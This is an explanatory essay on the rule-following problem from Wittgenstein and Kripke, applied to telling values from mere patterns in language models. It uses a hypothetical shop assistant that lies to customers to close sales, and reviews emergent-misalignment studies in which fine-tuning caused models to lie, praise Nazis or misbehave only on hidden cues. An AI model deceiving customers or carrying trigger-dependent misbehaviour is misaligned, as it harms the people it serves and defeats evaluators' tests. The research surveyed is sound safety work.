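# Rule-following and the difference between a value and a regularity in language models

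## What it means to follow a rule, and how a language model comes to behave as it does

Rule-following, a topic in the philosophy of language and mind, concerns the difference between acting on a rule and merely acting in a way the rule happens to allow. Most of the modern discussion goes back to sections 138 to 242 of Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) and to Saul Kripke's 1982 book, which drew from those sections a sceptical argument that no fact about a person settles which rule they have been following. The topic now also applies to language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI assistants. Some companies that build these models say they want them to have values such as honesty, but most of the evidence that a model has such a value is a record of what it has written. Anyone judging whether the model holds the value or only shows a pattern that looks like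 it faces the same problem Wittgenstein raised about rules.

### Five terms

A regularity is a pattern in what a system does, described without saying what it ought to do. For example, a commuter might take the same seat on the train every morning. If she sits somewhere else on Thursday, she breaks the pattern but hasn't made a mistake.

A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way if certain circumstances arise, whether or not they do. Sugar in a dry cupboard is soluble, though its solubility shows only in water. *Do you believe in Deep Down?* (Jahn and Beck, 2023) pairs the sugar with a father who is disposed to pick up his children after school, which shows at two o'clock on a weekday. Unlike a regularity, a disposition covers cases that never happen, so a glass that nobody ever strikes can be as fragile as one that has shattered. A disposition can also be masked, as the Stanford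 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) discusses at some length. A carefully packed glass will survive a blow, and philosophers disagree about whether it still has the disposition to break when struck, or only the disposition to break when struck without its packing. This matters for anyone inferring a model's tendencies from its behaviour, because a tendency can be present and never show, either because the occasion never arose or because something else in the situation held it back.

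Conforming to a rule means behaving as the rule requires, for whatever reason. A driver stuck in a traffic jam conforms to the speed limit even if he doesn't know what it is. Following a rule means doing what it requires because one takes it as the standard for one's behavior. A driver follows the speed limit if he sees the sign on the same road, with nobody around, and slows down because that is the limit.

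It is hard to say what that "because" means. The natural suggestion is that it refers to an intention. *What Is It to Follow a Rule?* defends the account that a person follows a rule if and only if they intend to act in accordance with it and then act on that intention. This account has two known difficulties. First, Kripke's argument suggests that a rule requires more than anyone's intention could contain. Second, the philosopher Paul Boghossian pointed out a regress. A rule has the form "if this, do that", so a person who applies it has to infer the "do" from the "if". If inferring is itself a matter of following rules, that inference needs its own intention, which takes another inference to apply, and so on. The looser wording, "takes it as the standard", leaves open whether the taking is an intention or something more basic.

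Valuing is caring about something in a way that sets a standard for one's own conduct. Jahn and Beck's example is a romantic partnership. Someone who values theirs will compromise a career for it, respond emotionally to how it is going, and give the partner's needs special weight when deciding what to do. Philosophers largely agree on this description but disagree about what valuing itself is. Zhang's *Does valuing ice cream sandwiches make one a true gourmand* lists the main candidates: a desire to have a certain desire, a judgement that the thing is good, or some combination of judgement, motivation and emotion. Zhang also describes Peta, who judges ice cream sandwiches to be good and wants to eat the one in her hand, but wants it because her friends have made a bet. Without the bet, she would hardly ever buy one. Her judgement and desire merely occur together, and Zhang doubts that this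 counts as valuing. Similarly, a shopkeeper might think honesty is good and tell the truth all day, but only because a colleague is listening.

Jahn and Beck distinguish two answers to the question of how much more than a disposition valuing requires. On the surface-account, to value something is just to have enough of the characteristic dispositions. On the layer-account, valuing is an underlying mental state that represents the thing as valuable and causes those dispositions. A sufficiently thorough study of how someone tends to act, feel and deliberate would settle what they value if the surface-account is right, but would only provide evidence of it if the layer-account is right.

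### The pupil who adds two

Wittgenstein's example in section 185 of the *Investigations* is an arithmetic lesson. Ginsborg (2020), in *Wittgenstein on Going On*, stresses how long the lesson has already lasted by that section. The teacher first has the pupil copy numerals, perhaps guiding his hand, then write 0 to 9 on his own, then carry on into the tens. Next, the teacher gives orders such as "+1", for the ordinary number series, and "+2", for 0, 2, 4, 6, 8. The pupil does well on numbers up to 1,000, but when the teacher has him continue the "+2" series past that, he writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012.

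The teacher tells him to look at what he is doing, but he doesn't see the problem. In one version he points at the series and protests, "But I went on in the same way!" Repeating the old examples doesn't help, because he accepts all of them. Wittgenstein comments that this person naturally understands the order as other people would understand an order to add 2 up to 1,000, 4 up to 2,000, 6 up to 3,000, and so on.

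The puzzle is what makes 1,004 wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that a step is correct if it accords with the rule. After 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, for example, the continuation 12, 14, 16 accords with "add 2" and 13, 19, 20 does not. But this assumes that "add 2" is the rule in force. Everything the pupil wrote up to 1,000 accords equally well with "add 2" and with the odd rule he seems to have picked up.

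The difficulty seems to apply to the teacher's knowledge of her own mind as well as to her knowledge of the pupil's. She might say that 1,004 is wrong because it isn't what she meant. In section 186, Wittgenstein asks whether she also meant, when she gave the order, that the pupil should write 1,868 after 1,866, and 100,036 after 100,034. She surely never thought of those numbers. If she looks back for something in her mind that dealt with the step after 1,000, she is unlikely to find that either.

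Readers of Wittgenstein disagree about what the example shows. Kripke, Michael Dummett and Crispin Wright take it as part of a challenge to the ordinary idea of following a rule. John McDowell and Barry Stroud think it exposes a mistake in how people set up the problem. According to McDowell, the mistake is to suppose that one must be able to work out the rule without taking part in practices such as counting by twos. He thinks people who do take part can simply know which rule someone is following. McDowell also describes continuing the series as putting one's understanding of "add 2" into practice. Ginsborg objects that this doesn't fit a pupil who is still learning the rule, because his error can't be a failure to apply a rule he already grasps. She thinks he goes wrong in a more primitive way, by failing to go on as he and his teacher did before. In her view, the ability to go on later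 makes it possible to grasp rules.

McDowell's response relies on a shared practice, which is reasonable to assume among people who count together. It is harder to apply to a language model, because an assessor is trying to find out, among other things, whether the model takes part in human practices or only produces text resembling that of people who do.

### Where a model's behaviour comes from

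A language model gets its behaviour in stages. In the first and largest stage, its developers run it over an enormous quantity of text and adjust its internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could follow. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) describes the result as a probability for each token across a finite set of types of context, finite because a model can take in only so much text at once. The paper compares this to a disposition, since it also yields answers for contexts that were not in the training text. It treats the training text as the counterpart of a person's finite history of using a word, which puts the model roughly where the pupil is when he reaches 1,000.

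At this stage, a model continues a swindler's letter just as it would a textbook. The next stage, fine-tuning, shapes how the model behaves by training it further on example answers or on ratings of its own answers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls fine-tuning the part of training that turns a predictive text model into an AI assistant (quoted in Willison, 2024). With Claude 3, the company also began using fine-tuning to train character traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness. Like the first stage, fine-tuning works by changing probabilities, so that a false answer to a customer, for example, becomes much less likely.

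The developers may well be aiming at more than a shift in probabilities. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out what Anthropic wants from its models, generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules. By good values it means genuine care together with the practical wisdom to act on it. One reason it gives for this preference is that training a model in even a narrow behaviour often has broad effects. Suppose developers train a model always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns to emotional matters, even in the unusual cases where that doesn't serve the person. The model might learn that rule, or it might learn something like "protect yourself first", which fits the same examples but would lead to quite different conduct elsewhere. The document describes this as a risk and reports no experiment, but the problem is like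 that of the arithmetic lesson, in which the teacher means one thing, the examples fit several, and the difference comes out later. Anthropic also concedes that Claude's outputs might not always adhere to the document. A developer's intention to instil a value is therefore a reason to look for that value in the model, but only weak evidence that the model has it.

The last stage, sampling, happens each time someone uses the model. To write an answer, the system draws a token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, computes new probabilities and draws again. Suppose a customer asks whether a coat is waterproof, the coat isn't, and the model gives "No" a probability of 0.99 and "Yes" a probability of 0.01. Then about one in a hundred customers who ask this in exactly these words will get "Yes", and the tokens that follow will probably fit the "Yes", making a fluent false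 answer. The system follows the same procedure for that customer as for the other ninety-nine. A developer can remove this source of variation by having the system always take the most probable token. The answer can still vary with the wording, because a slightly different question gives different probabilities, and for some wording "Yes" may be the most probable token.

Many newer systems write a good deal before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) credits significant recent gains in capability to techniques that let a system use more computing power on these intermediate steps. The steps can include sentences like "I should tell the customer the truth". The model produces such a sentence in the same way as it produces the answer, one sampled token after another. The sentence may well influence what comes next, but it is more behaviour to be interpreted with the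 rest of what the model does, rather than the rule itself. Similarly, the pupil's words "I went on in the same way" leave open which way he meant.

### The proposal

We should therefore expect a language model to deviate occasionally, whether or not it holds values, just as people do. Someone who values honesty will sometimes lie, and someone who has never lied may never have had a reason to. So we can't tell from the number of deviations whether a system holds a value or only shows a pattern.

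The proposal examined here is that a value differs from a pattern because its holder treats deviations as mistakes, corrects itself, and is open to assessment by others. The driver at midnight who notices that she is well over the limit thinks "too fast" and brakes. If her passenger complains, she admits it or explains that she is on her way to the hospital. The commuter who sits in a different seat doesn't think she has made a mistake or move back, and it would be odd to ask her to justify herself.

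*Asymmetric Communication* (2026), a paper on language models, uses Wittgenstein to draw a similar distinction between conforming to a rule and following it. A machine can produce sequences that match arithmetic without following the rule of addition, because following a rule requires a place in a practice where others can evaluate, correct and justify what one does. On this account, rule-following depends almost entirely on the surrounding practice. In the proposal, it depends partly on the holder, who treats a lapse as a mistake and corrects it, and partly on the practice, since answering to assessment takes at least two parties.

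*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) requires values to become stable constraints on how an agent represents reasons and consequences, a condition that the proposal doesn't mention. Values may come from outside, as human values do, but an instruction that disappears with the prompt doesn't qualify. This matters in practice because a business that deploys a model usually writes a standing prompt, which the model receives before the customer's first message. If the assistant tells the truth only while that prompt includes "be honest", and would lie just as smoothly if the prompt told it to, then honesty looks more like the business's policy than the assistant's value. Self-correction could depend on the prompt in the same way, so an assessor who applies the proposal would do well to vary the prompt.

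### A shop assistant's record

An invented example illustrates what each test can do. A shop uses a language model to answer customers' questions online. In 1,000 recorded conversations, the model had a reason to deceive the customer, usually because the true answer was likely to lose a sale. It told the truth in 990 and lied in 10. The candidate value is honesty, in the form "do not assert what you take to be false".

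The word "lied" assumes that the assistant takes things to be true or false, so here it means that the assistant had the correct information, for instance in the product description, and told the customer the opposite. This rules out errors caused by a wrong catalogue. It doesn't rule out misreadings of the description, which may explain some of the ten.

An honesty rate of 99 percent is good evidence of a regularity, but very different models could produce it. One might have a fixed 1 percent chance of lying in each such conversation. It would tell 10 lies per 1,000 conversations on average, and the number would fall between 4 and 16 in roughly 96 out of 100 batches of that size. Another might have no chance of lying in most conversations but lie every time in one rare kind, which happens to appear ten times in the record.

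## Step 1. List the rules that fit the model's record

To find out whether the shop assistant is honest, an assessor can start by listing the other rules that would have produced the same conversations. The list has no end because, as Kripke argued, any finite record fits infinitely many rules.

### Plus and quus

Kripke uses a sum instead of Wittgenstein's series. Suppose a woman has never added a number as large as 57. Everyone has some such limit, because everyone has done only a finite number of sums. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125.

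A sceptic tells her that she should have said 5. According to him, she has always used "plus" for a different function, quus, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* gives as follows:

- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x quus y = 5, otherwise

Both functions give the same answers for all her past sums. For example, 12 plus 10 and 12 quus 10 are both 22. If she meant quus all along, the answer 5 agrees with her past use of the word, and she got confused when she said 125.

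The sceptic agrees that adding 68 to 57 gives 125, and doubts only that she ever used "plus" to mean adding. He also grants that she remembers every sum she has done, calculates without error, and has access to every fact about her mind and behaviour that could bear on what she meant. He even admits that his suggestion is wild and no doubt false. But if it is false, some fact about her must make it false, and he asks her to name that fact.

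Her past sums don't settle which function she meant, since they fit both. She might say that she was following a general instruction to add two numbers by counting out two heaps of marbles, pushing them together and counting the lot. But she has counted only a finite number of heaps, so the sceptic can ask whether by "count" she meant counting or something that agrees with counting only for small heaps. If she explains "count" with a further instruction, he can ask the same about its words. A picture or feeling that came to mind whenever she said "plus" wouldn't help either, because she would still have to interpret the picture.

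On the sceptic's behalf, Kripke argues that the other candidates also fail, including her dispositions, the simplicity of addition and the workings of a calculating machine (see Step 2). The sceptic concludes that no fact about her past made "plus" mean plus. The same then holds for the present, since her use of the word today is open to the same challenge. The sceptic starts with the past only because he needs his own words to mean something while he states the challenge. Kripke himself finds the conclusion intolerable, and Step 6 covers his response, which relies on the speaker's community.

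### Whether the question is about knowledge

Most readers, Boghossian among them, think Kripke's sceptical argument is about what fixes the rule a speaker follows, even though the sceptic's question, "How do you know you meant plus?", is phrased in terms of knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why. Someone who doubts our knowledge of the past usually says that memory can fail or that evidence has gone missing, but Kripke's sceptic grants the speaker all the evidence and a perfect memory. If she still can't find the fact that settles what she meant, the best explanation is that there isn't one. Miller defends this reading in *Kripke's Wittgenstein's Skepticism about Rules and Meaning* (2024), which treats the talk of knowledge and justification as merely a "dramatic device" for an argument about facts.

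Ginsborg disagrees with the usual reading, on which meaning is in doubt as soon as nobody can cite a fact that constitutes it. In *Putting Wittgenstein Back into Kripkenstein* (2024), she traces the problem to a worry about whether a speaker knows how to go on with an expression, which she thinks is closer to Wittgenstein. This also fits her account of the pupil, which starts from the ability to go on and introduces rules later.

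Both readings give the same list of rival rules, but they differ on how much the assessor could narrow it with more information. She has far less information than the woman in Kripke's story. She has 1,000 conversations and perhaps no access to the training data, so much of her uncertainty comes from not knowing the facts. If Boghossian is right, she could learn all of those facts and still have more than one rule left.

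### From plus to honesty

The argument applies to more than numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an action can accord with an intention just as an answer can accord with a rule. If someone intends to see a play on Wednesday, going to the theatre accords with the intention and staying at home to mark exams doesn't. Beliefs and desires work similarly. Boghossian adds that the sceptical arguments rely on features of content and not on what has it, so they would apply to anything said to have content, "whether it was mental or not".

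A value seems to have content in this sense. Someone who accepts that lying is wrong, an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, has settled something about how she ought to act from then on. But she had encountered only a limited number of lies when she accepted this, and a sceptic can ask what makes her value apply to the next one.

How directly Kripke's argument applies to values depends on what valuing is. On the layer-account, valuing is a state that represents something as valuable, so we can ask what makes that state represent honesty rather than something that has coincided with honesty so far, just as we asked what makes "plus" mean addition. On the surface-account, a value consists of dispositions, so the argument applies only if Kripke is right that dispositions can't determine which rule someone is following.

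Everyone who understands addition agrees about 68 + 57, but honest people disagree about whether keeping a surprise party secret is a lie. An assessor listing rules that fit a model's record on honesty will therefore find reasonable rival rules as well as absurd ones.

Suppose that in each of its ten lies, the shop assistant told a customer that a clearance item was the last one left, although the stock list showed more. Customers can't see the stock list, and the shop gives no refunds on clearance items. In the other 990 conversations, the customer would have discovered a false answer when the parcel arrived and sent the item back. No order in the record came to more than £400.

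| Rule | The 990 true answers | The ten lies | An untried case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty: do not assert what you take to be false | Required | Forbidden | Requires the truth everywhere |
| Tell the customer nothing false that they could find out | Required | Allowed | Allows a lie about which farm the wool came from |
| Say whatever earns the most after refunds | Required | Required | Requires a lie about a leaky clearance coat, if the lie would sell it |
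| "Quonesty": be honest on orders up to £500, and above that say whatever closes the sale | Required | Forbidden | Requires a lie on an order for £600, if the lie would close the sale |

Quonesty is the quus-like rule. It agrees with honesty about every conversation in the record, including the ten that broke both rules, and differs only on orders larger than any the assistant has handled. The other two rivals, including the refund rule, arguably fit the record better than honesty does, because neither counts the ten lies as mistakes. The number of mistakes an assessor finds therefore depends on which rule the assessor assumes.

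### How long the list is

We can count the alternatives to honesty without inventing more rules like quonesty, which may seem contrived. If we assume that the assistant either lies or tells the truth in each situation missing from the record, then one such situation, such as an order for £600, leaves two ways for its behaviour to continue. A second, such as a customer asking about a recalled product, makes four, and every further situation doubles the number. So k untried situations leave 2 to the power k possible continuations, and 20 leave 1,048,576. The assistant tells the truth throughout in exactly one of these, and the other 1,048,575 fit the 1,000 conversations just as well.

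The count of continuations shows how little a test achieves by elimination alone. If the assessor tries one of the 20 situations, she halves the number, to 524,288. If she tries all 20, only one continuation remains for those situations, but a customer may still bring a twenty-first that she hasn't tried. The count doesn't mean that the chance of honesty is one in a million, because it treats all the continuations alike, and many are patterns we'd be surprised to see in any model, such as lying only in the third, eighth and eleventh situations.

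### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The users hadn't asked for flaws, and the answers didn't mention them. The model continued these examples in a way that surprised the researchers, by misbehaving in conversations unrelated to code. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), it praised Nazis, lied about factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice. Betley's group called this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means roughly that the model acts against human values and interests.

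The 6,000 examples fit "write insecure code", but they also fit "harm the user when he won't notice" and "behave as a malicious person would". These rules are hard to tell apart if the model is tested only on requests for code. Even the broader rules hold only some of the time. Researchers usually have a second language model score each answer for alignment and coherence. By this measure, about 20 percent of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Betley's group chose those eight after the fact because the answers were interesting, and that the rate was 6 percent on 48 questions fixed in advance.

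Neither of two control datasets made the model broadly misaligned. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as showing students what to avoid. Its answers were identical to those in the harmful dataset, so the code alone can't explain the difference. Betley's group suggested that the teaching request makes the answer understandable without any bad intention.

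*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) found a similar contrast without any training. The experimenters put eight harmful answers into a model's prompt, either as demonstrations or as documents. When the harmful answers were financial advice, the model's answers to other questions were misaligned 32.4 percent of the time after demonstrations and 0.7 percent after documents. The figures for sports advice were nearly the same.

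Later tests showed that training on the teaching control can also cause misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on it, and almost none of the model's answers to the standard eight questions were misaligned. When they added a note to the same questions saying that the user was preparing materials for a class, the rate rose to 7.1 percent. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with or without the note. GPT-4o barely showed the effect, at 0.3 percent.

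In another experiment, the same group trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. This is about as close to quonesty as a real case is likely to come. The model behaves well on every question in the standard test but misbehaves, though only some of the time, on a kind of question that the test leaves out.

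It is less clear how widely the original result holds. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced it in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Training on bad advice in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance, produced broad misalignment, while training on good advice in the same fields produced none. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that training on insecure code lowered alignment in all four large models tested. But Schreiber and Goldstein found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters.

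They also found that misalignment outside the coding task came late in training. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 percent of the insecure-code task by step 8 of 40, with no significant misalignment elsewhere. By step 40 it was clearly misaligned. An assessor who looked only at the model's code would have found it similar at both steps.

Accidental features of the examples can also matter. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. Forty safe examples seemed to cure the resulting misalignment, and further risky examples didn't bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, risky data could misalign the model again, so the model had learned from the length of the answers as well as from the caution they were meant to teach.

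Checking each example for bad behaviour doesn't solve this. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on examples that were all acceptable in context, such as choosing farm animals by sex for breeding. They then asked the models about fairness between men and women, for instance at work. The share of misaligned answers rose from between 0.6 and 3.4 percent before training to between 29.2 and 51.1 percent after it. The test questions were worded like the training examples, which probably made the effect larger, though in a parallel experiment on privacy the effect persisted after rewording. On the eight standard questions, no more than 2 percent of answers from the models trained on the breeding examples were misaligned. "Choose by sex when breeding animals" and "choose by sex" fit the training data equally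 well, and the models partly learned the broader rule.

Researchers still disagree about why narrow training spreads in this way. Some think it strengthens a malicious persona already latent in the model, some think the model picks up the intention its examples imply, and others point to the training process. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, note that these explanations are hard to compare because each rests on different models and data. In their own tests, which covered eight models and 13 training sets, models with almost the same overall rate of misalignment differed considerably in whether they deceived, flattered or discriminated.

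### Training data and benchmarks as finite histories

Barman and colleagues extend their comparison of training text with a finite history of use to model testing. Developers usually check whether a model has learned the right thing with a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with agreed answers, often chosen to differ from the training text. Barman and colleagues argue that success on a benchmark adds cases to the history, which remains finite, so even a perfect score doesn't show that the model has the rule for cases beyond it. They support this with arithmetic experiments, which Step 2 describes.

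Learning theorists have studied a simple strategy for claims about all cases: assume the claim is true, and give it up at the first counterexample. An assessor could treat the assistant as honest until she catches it in a lie. If it does lie somewhere, and she keeps testing every kind of case, she'll eventually find out. If it never lies, she will have been right from the start, but she'll never be in a position to say so, however long she tests. Barman and colleagues also object that the strategy assumes the words in the claim keep the same meaning as the cases accumulate, which Kripke's sceptic disputes.

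### Whether this is only doubt about induction

A natural objection is that philosophers have known about this doubt since David Hume. Past sunrises don't prove that the sun will rise tomorrow, but people sensibly expect it to. If the doubt about the shop assistant is the same, it gives no special reason to distrust a good record.

Kripke's own comparisons encourage this response. *Some oddities in Kripke's Wittgenstein on rules and private language* describes it as strange that Kripke calls the scepticism new while likening it to arguments in Hume and Nelson Goodman, among others. Goodman's example is the invented colour "grue", which applies to things that are green before a certain date and blue afterwards. Until that date, every green emerald fits "grue" as well as "green", just as every small sum fits quus as well as plus.

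Barman and colleagues reply that Kripke's target, the idea that past use fixes meaning, is narrower than Hume's. We can test whether this difference is real by imagining that the assessor has a transcript of everything the assistant will ever say. Hume's doubt is gone, because no unseen cases remain. But if the transcript shows that the assistant lies on most orders above £500, she still can't tell from it whether the assistant follows honesty badly or quonesty well. This question doesn't arise for emeralds, because they wouldn't be making a mistake even if they all turned blue tomorrow.

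So Kripke's question is different from Hume's, but much of what Barman and colleagues say about benchmarks depends only on Hume's. When they consider whether a model's probabilities could determine the rule, they ask what justifies assuming that untested cases will resemble the tested ones. This is the problem of induction applied to a test set. The response is correct that a benchmark is a sample, with the usual strengths and weaknesses of samples.

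The ordinary weaknesses of induction can still be serious. It works well when new cases resemble old ones in the respects that matter, but with a language model it is hard to know which respects those are. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) made some progress on this in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* by measuring, before any harmful training, how close each of 822 test questions lay to the harmful training examples in the model's internal representations. Closer questions tended to get more malicious answers after training, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They averaged the answers over groups of up to 20 questions and reported results for the internal layer that predicted best, so the method forecasts which kinds of question will get malicious answers better than it forecasts single answers.

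That supports the view that the doubt is ordinary, because it means some continuations are much more likely than others and a careful person can tell which. But Li and colleagues had the training examples and access to the inside of the model, and the shop has neither. Dubiński and colleagues think a tester who doesn't know the harmful examples is unlikely to guess the cue that triggers the behaviour, and few people with only the shop's records would think to ask about a fishing trip.

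## Step 2. See how far further evidence narrows the list

The assessor can go beyond the 1,000 recorded conversations. She can test the shop assistant on new cases, prefer the simpler rules on her list and, if the developer gives her access, examine how the model works inside. Each method resembles a reply that philosophers have made to Kripke's sceptic, and the objections to those replies help show what the evidence can settle.

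### More test cases

A model is easier to test than a person because the assessor can stage an order for £600 and run it 300 times, starting the model afresh each time. If the assistant tells the truth in every run, she can be 95 percent confident that it lies in fewer than 1 percent of orders like this one, because a system that lied in 1 percent of them would get through 300 runs without a lie only about 5 percent of the time. That more or less removes quonesty with a £500 limit from her list, but leaves quonesty with a £5,000 limit on it.

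The assessor measures a disposition in this way, and according to dispositionalism, dispositions determine the rule. In the simple version set out by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman means addition by "plus" because she is disposed to answer with the sum. Even if she had never added 68 and 57, she was already disposed to say 125. The theory is supposed to describe her dispositions without using words like "means" or "intends". That would suit the assessor, who can record what the assistant does without first deciding whether the assistant means anything.

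Kripke raised three objections to dispositionalism. Step 3 covers two of them, the error problem and the normativity problem. The other, the finitude problem, is that a person's dispositions, like her past behaviour, cover only finitely many cases. Some numbers are so long that the woman would die before she finished reading them, so she isn't disposed to answer with their sum. The sceptic can therefore redefine quaddition so that it agrees with addition on every number she could handle and gives 5 for the rest, and her dispositions will fit both functions.

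A language model's dispositions are finite in a more exact sense, because its input has a maximum length. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and room for 100,000 tokens of input has 10 to the power 500,000 possible prompts of full length. It has a disposition for each of those prompts, but none for a pair of numbers too long to fit.

Simon Blackburn replied that ordinary dispositions are also unlimited in a sense. A glass could break in infinitely many places and under infinitely many blows. Nobody could get it to Alpha Centauri before it decayed, but it still seems true that it would break if struck there. Blackburn thinks a person's dispositions similarly extend to sums she could never do. The right answer to such a sum is the one she would reach by repeating the procedures she is disposed to use, as many times as it takes.

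This reply has two problems. Using a procedure already involves following a rule, so Blackburn can't appeal to procedures to settle whether the woman follows one. Boghossian adds that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri and still be the same kind of thing, whereas the woman might need a brain the size of the universe to add the largest numbers. She would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess with a brain like that, but nobody would conclude that she has the potential to become world champion.

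Developers can enlarge a model so that it takes in more text. But this changes the model, usually through further training, so the larger model's answers are weak evidence of what the smaller one was disposed to do.

Boghossian seems to be right about addition, but his point matters less for honesty. The assessor only needs to know about conversations the shop assistant could actually have. All of these are short enough for it to process, but there are far too many for her to try.

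She might do better to test a wider range of situations instead of more orders. Henry Jackman argues that Kripke's objections only work against a version of dispositionalism that ties each word to a single disposition, and that the theory survives if all of a speaker's dispositions together fix what she means. On a view like his, the relevant evidence would also include how the assistant describes a product to a supplier, or what it does when a customer asks it to help mislead someone else.

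### Sums with the rule supplied

Barman and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to Blackburn's idea of repeating a procedure. They put a rule for column addition in the prompt and varied only how many times a model had to apply it. The model must add the last digits of the two numbers and any carry, write the last digit of the result in front of the answer so far, drop the last digit of each number, and repeat. For 95 + 17, it should write 2 and carry 1, then write 1 and carry 1, and finally put the last carry in front to get 112. The researchers set 100 sums at each of seven lengths, from 5 digits to 35, and asked for every intermediate state as well as the sum.

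Accuracy fell as the sums got longer. Qwen3-32B got 90 percent of the sums right at 5 digits and 39 percent at 35. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct fell from 82 percent to zero over the same range, and the smaller models were below 5 percent by 25 digits.

The fall alone doesn't show that the models lacked the rule, because people also fail at long sums. Someone who knows how to add but slips on one column in fifty would get about 90 percent of 5-digit sums right and about 49 percent of 35-digit sums. Qwen's results are only a little worse than that. Llama got 82 percent of 5-digit sums right, and its score on 35-digit sums was much lower than the roughly 25 percent that a steady rate of slips would give.

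The intermediate states are better evidence. Qwen executed the rule correctly in only 24 of its 90 correct 5-digit sums. Across all the lengths tested, it dropped the last digits correctly more than 99.9 percent of the time, but its carries were right only 49.4 percent of the time, about what it would have scored by always giving the same carry. For 55,900 + 40,560, it put a zero in front of the answer at every step, ended in a state that would have given 100,000, and then wrote the correct sum, 96,460. The figure of 24 may be too high, because according to an appendix to the paper, a more lenient comparison of the states still found no correct execution.

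So Qwen got most of its correct sums by a different method from the one it wrote down. A pupil who does a sum in his head and then makes up the working would write something similar.

These are open models, far weaker than the leading systems of late 2026, and Qwen ran with its option to reason at length before answering switched off. The accuracy figures are therefore a poor guide to what current models can do. The method still applies to them, because an assessor who only checks answers can't tell whether a system applied the rule it was given.

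A model can also state a rule correctly and then fail to apply it. In another of the group's experiments, models wrote a general formula for a word problem, such as the income of a woman who sells the eggs she doesn't eat or bake with, and then used their formula on a matching problem with new numbers. Qwen3-32B got the formula right for 191 of 214 problems. It answered 181 of those 191 correctly with ordinary numbers, but only 90 when the largest number in each problem had 13 digits. It did about as badly with the large numbers when it was given the same quantities without a formula, so the arithmetic was probably the obstacle. An assistant that defines honesty correctly might similarly fail to be honest when a case is hard.

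The group also trained some small models on addition and tested them on numbers slightly longer than any in the training examples:

| Model | Longest numbers in training | Correct within that length | 1 or 2 digits longer | 3 or 4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
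| Qwen3-0.6B with column positions | 20 digits | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

The Llama model looks much like a quadder. It adds well up to 15 digits but almost never gets the right answer at 16 or 17. Someone who had tested it only on sums of the length it was trained on would not have predicted this.

The two versions of Qwen3-0.6B differ only in that the second receives an extra signal showing which digits belong in the same column, though it has no instructions for carrying. Both learned from sums of up to 20 digits, but they continued very differently. Barman and colleagues conclude that the signal was mainly responsible because it constrained how the model extended its examples. So a model's continuation depends partly on things other than its examples, which raises the possibility that models, like people, favor some rules over others.

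### Simplicity

Most people who hear about quus feel that it is a cheat. David Lewis thought they were right, because adding larger numbers is going on in the same way as before, while quadding them is doing something different. But he also thought that this reaction needs support from a theory on which some properties are more natural than others, meaning that the things that share them are really alike. Having unit charge is perfectly natural. Addition is less so, and quaddition is "worse by a disjunction", because it follows one rule for small numbers and another for large ones. On this view, if a speaker's use of a word fits several candidate meanings, the word has the most natural of them, so "green" means green rather than grue.

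Lewis's appeal to naturalness differs from the advice to bet on simple hypotheses. A scientist prefers the simpler of two theories because she thinks it is more likely to be true. Someone might likewise favour addition as the simpler theory of what the woman meant. Kripke replies that this assumes there is a fact for the theory to be right about, which the sceptic denies. Lewis avoids this objection because he makes naturalness part of what constitutes the fact.

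Boghossian objects that he can't see any single notion of naturalness that covers both physical properties, where naturalness explains similarity and laws of nature, and mathematical functions. Values seem to make this harder, because it isn't obvious what would make honesty more natural than the rule of saying whatever earns the most after refunds.

Crispin Wright objects that the appeal to simplicity doesn't fit how speakers know what they mean. The woman knows straight away that 125 fits what she meant by "plus", but if simplicity settled the matter, she would apparently have to survey her past sums and infer the best explanation of them. We also normally take people's word for what they mean, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks why we should if the answer depends on objective facts about naturalness.

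Wright's objection is less of a problem for someone assessing a model, because she has to infer the model's rule from the outside anyway and has no reason yet to trust its reports of what it means.

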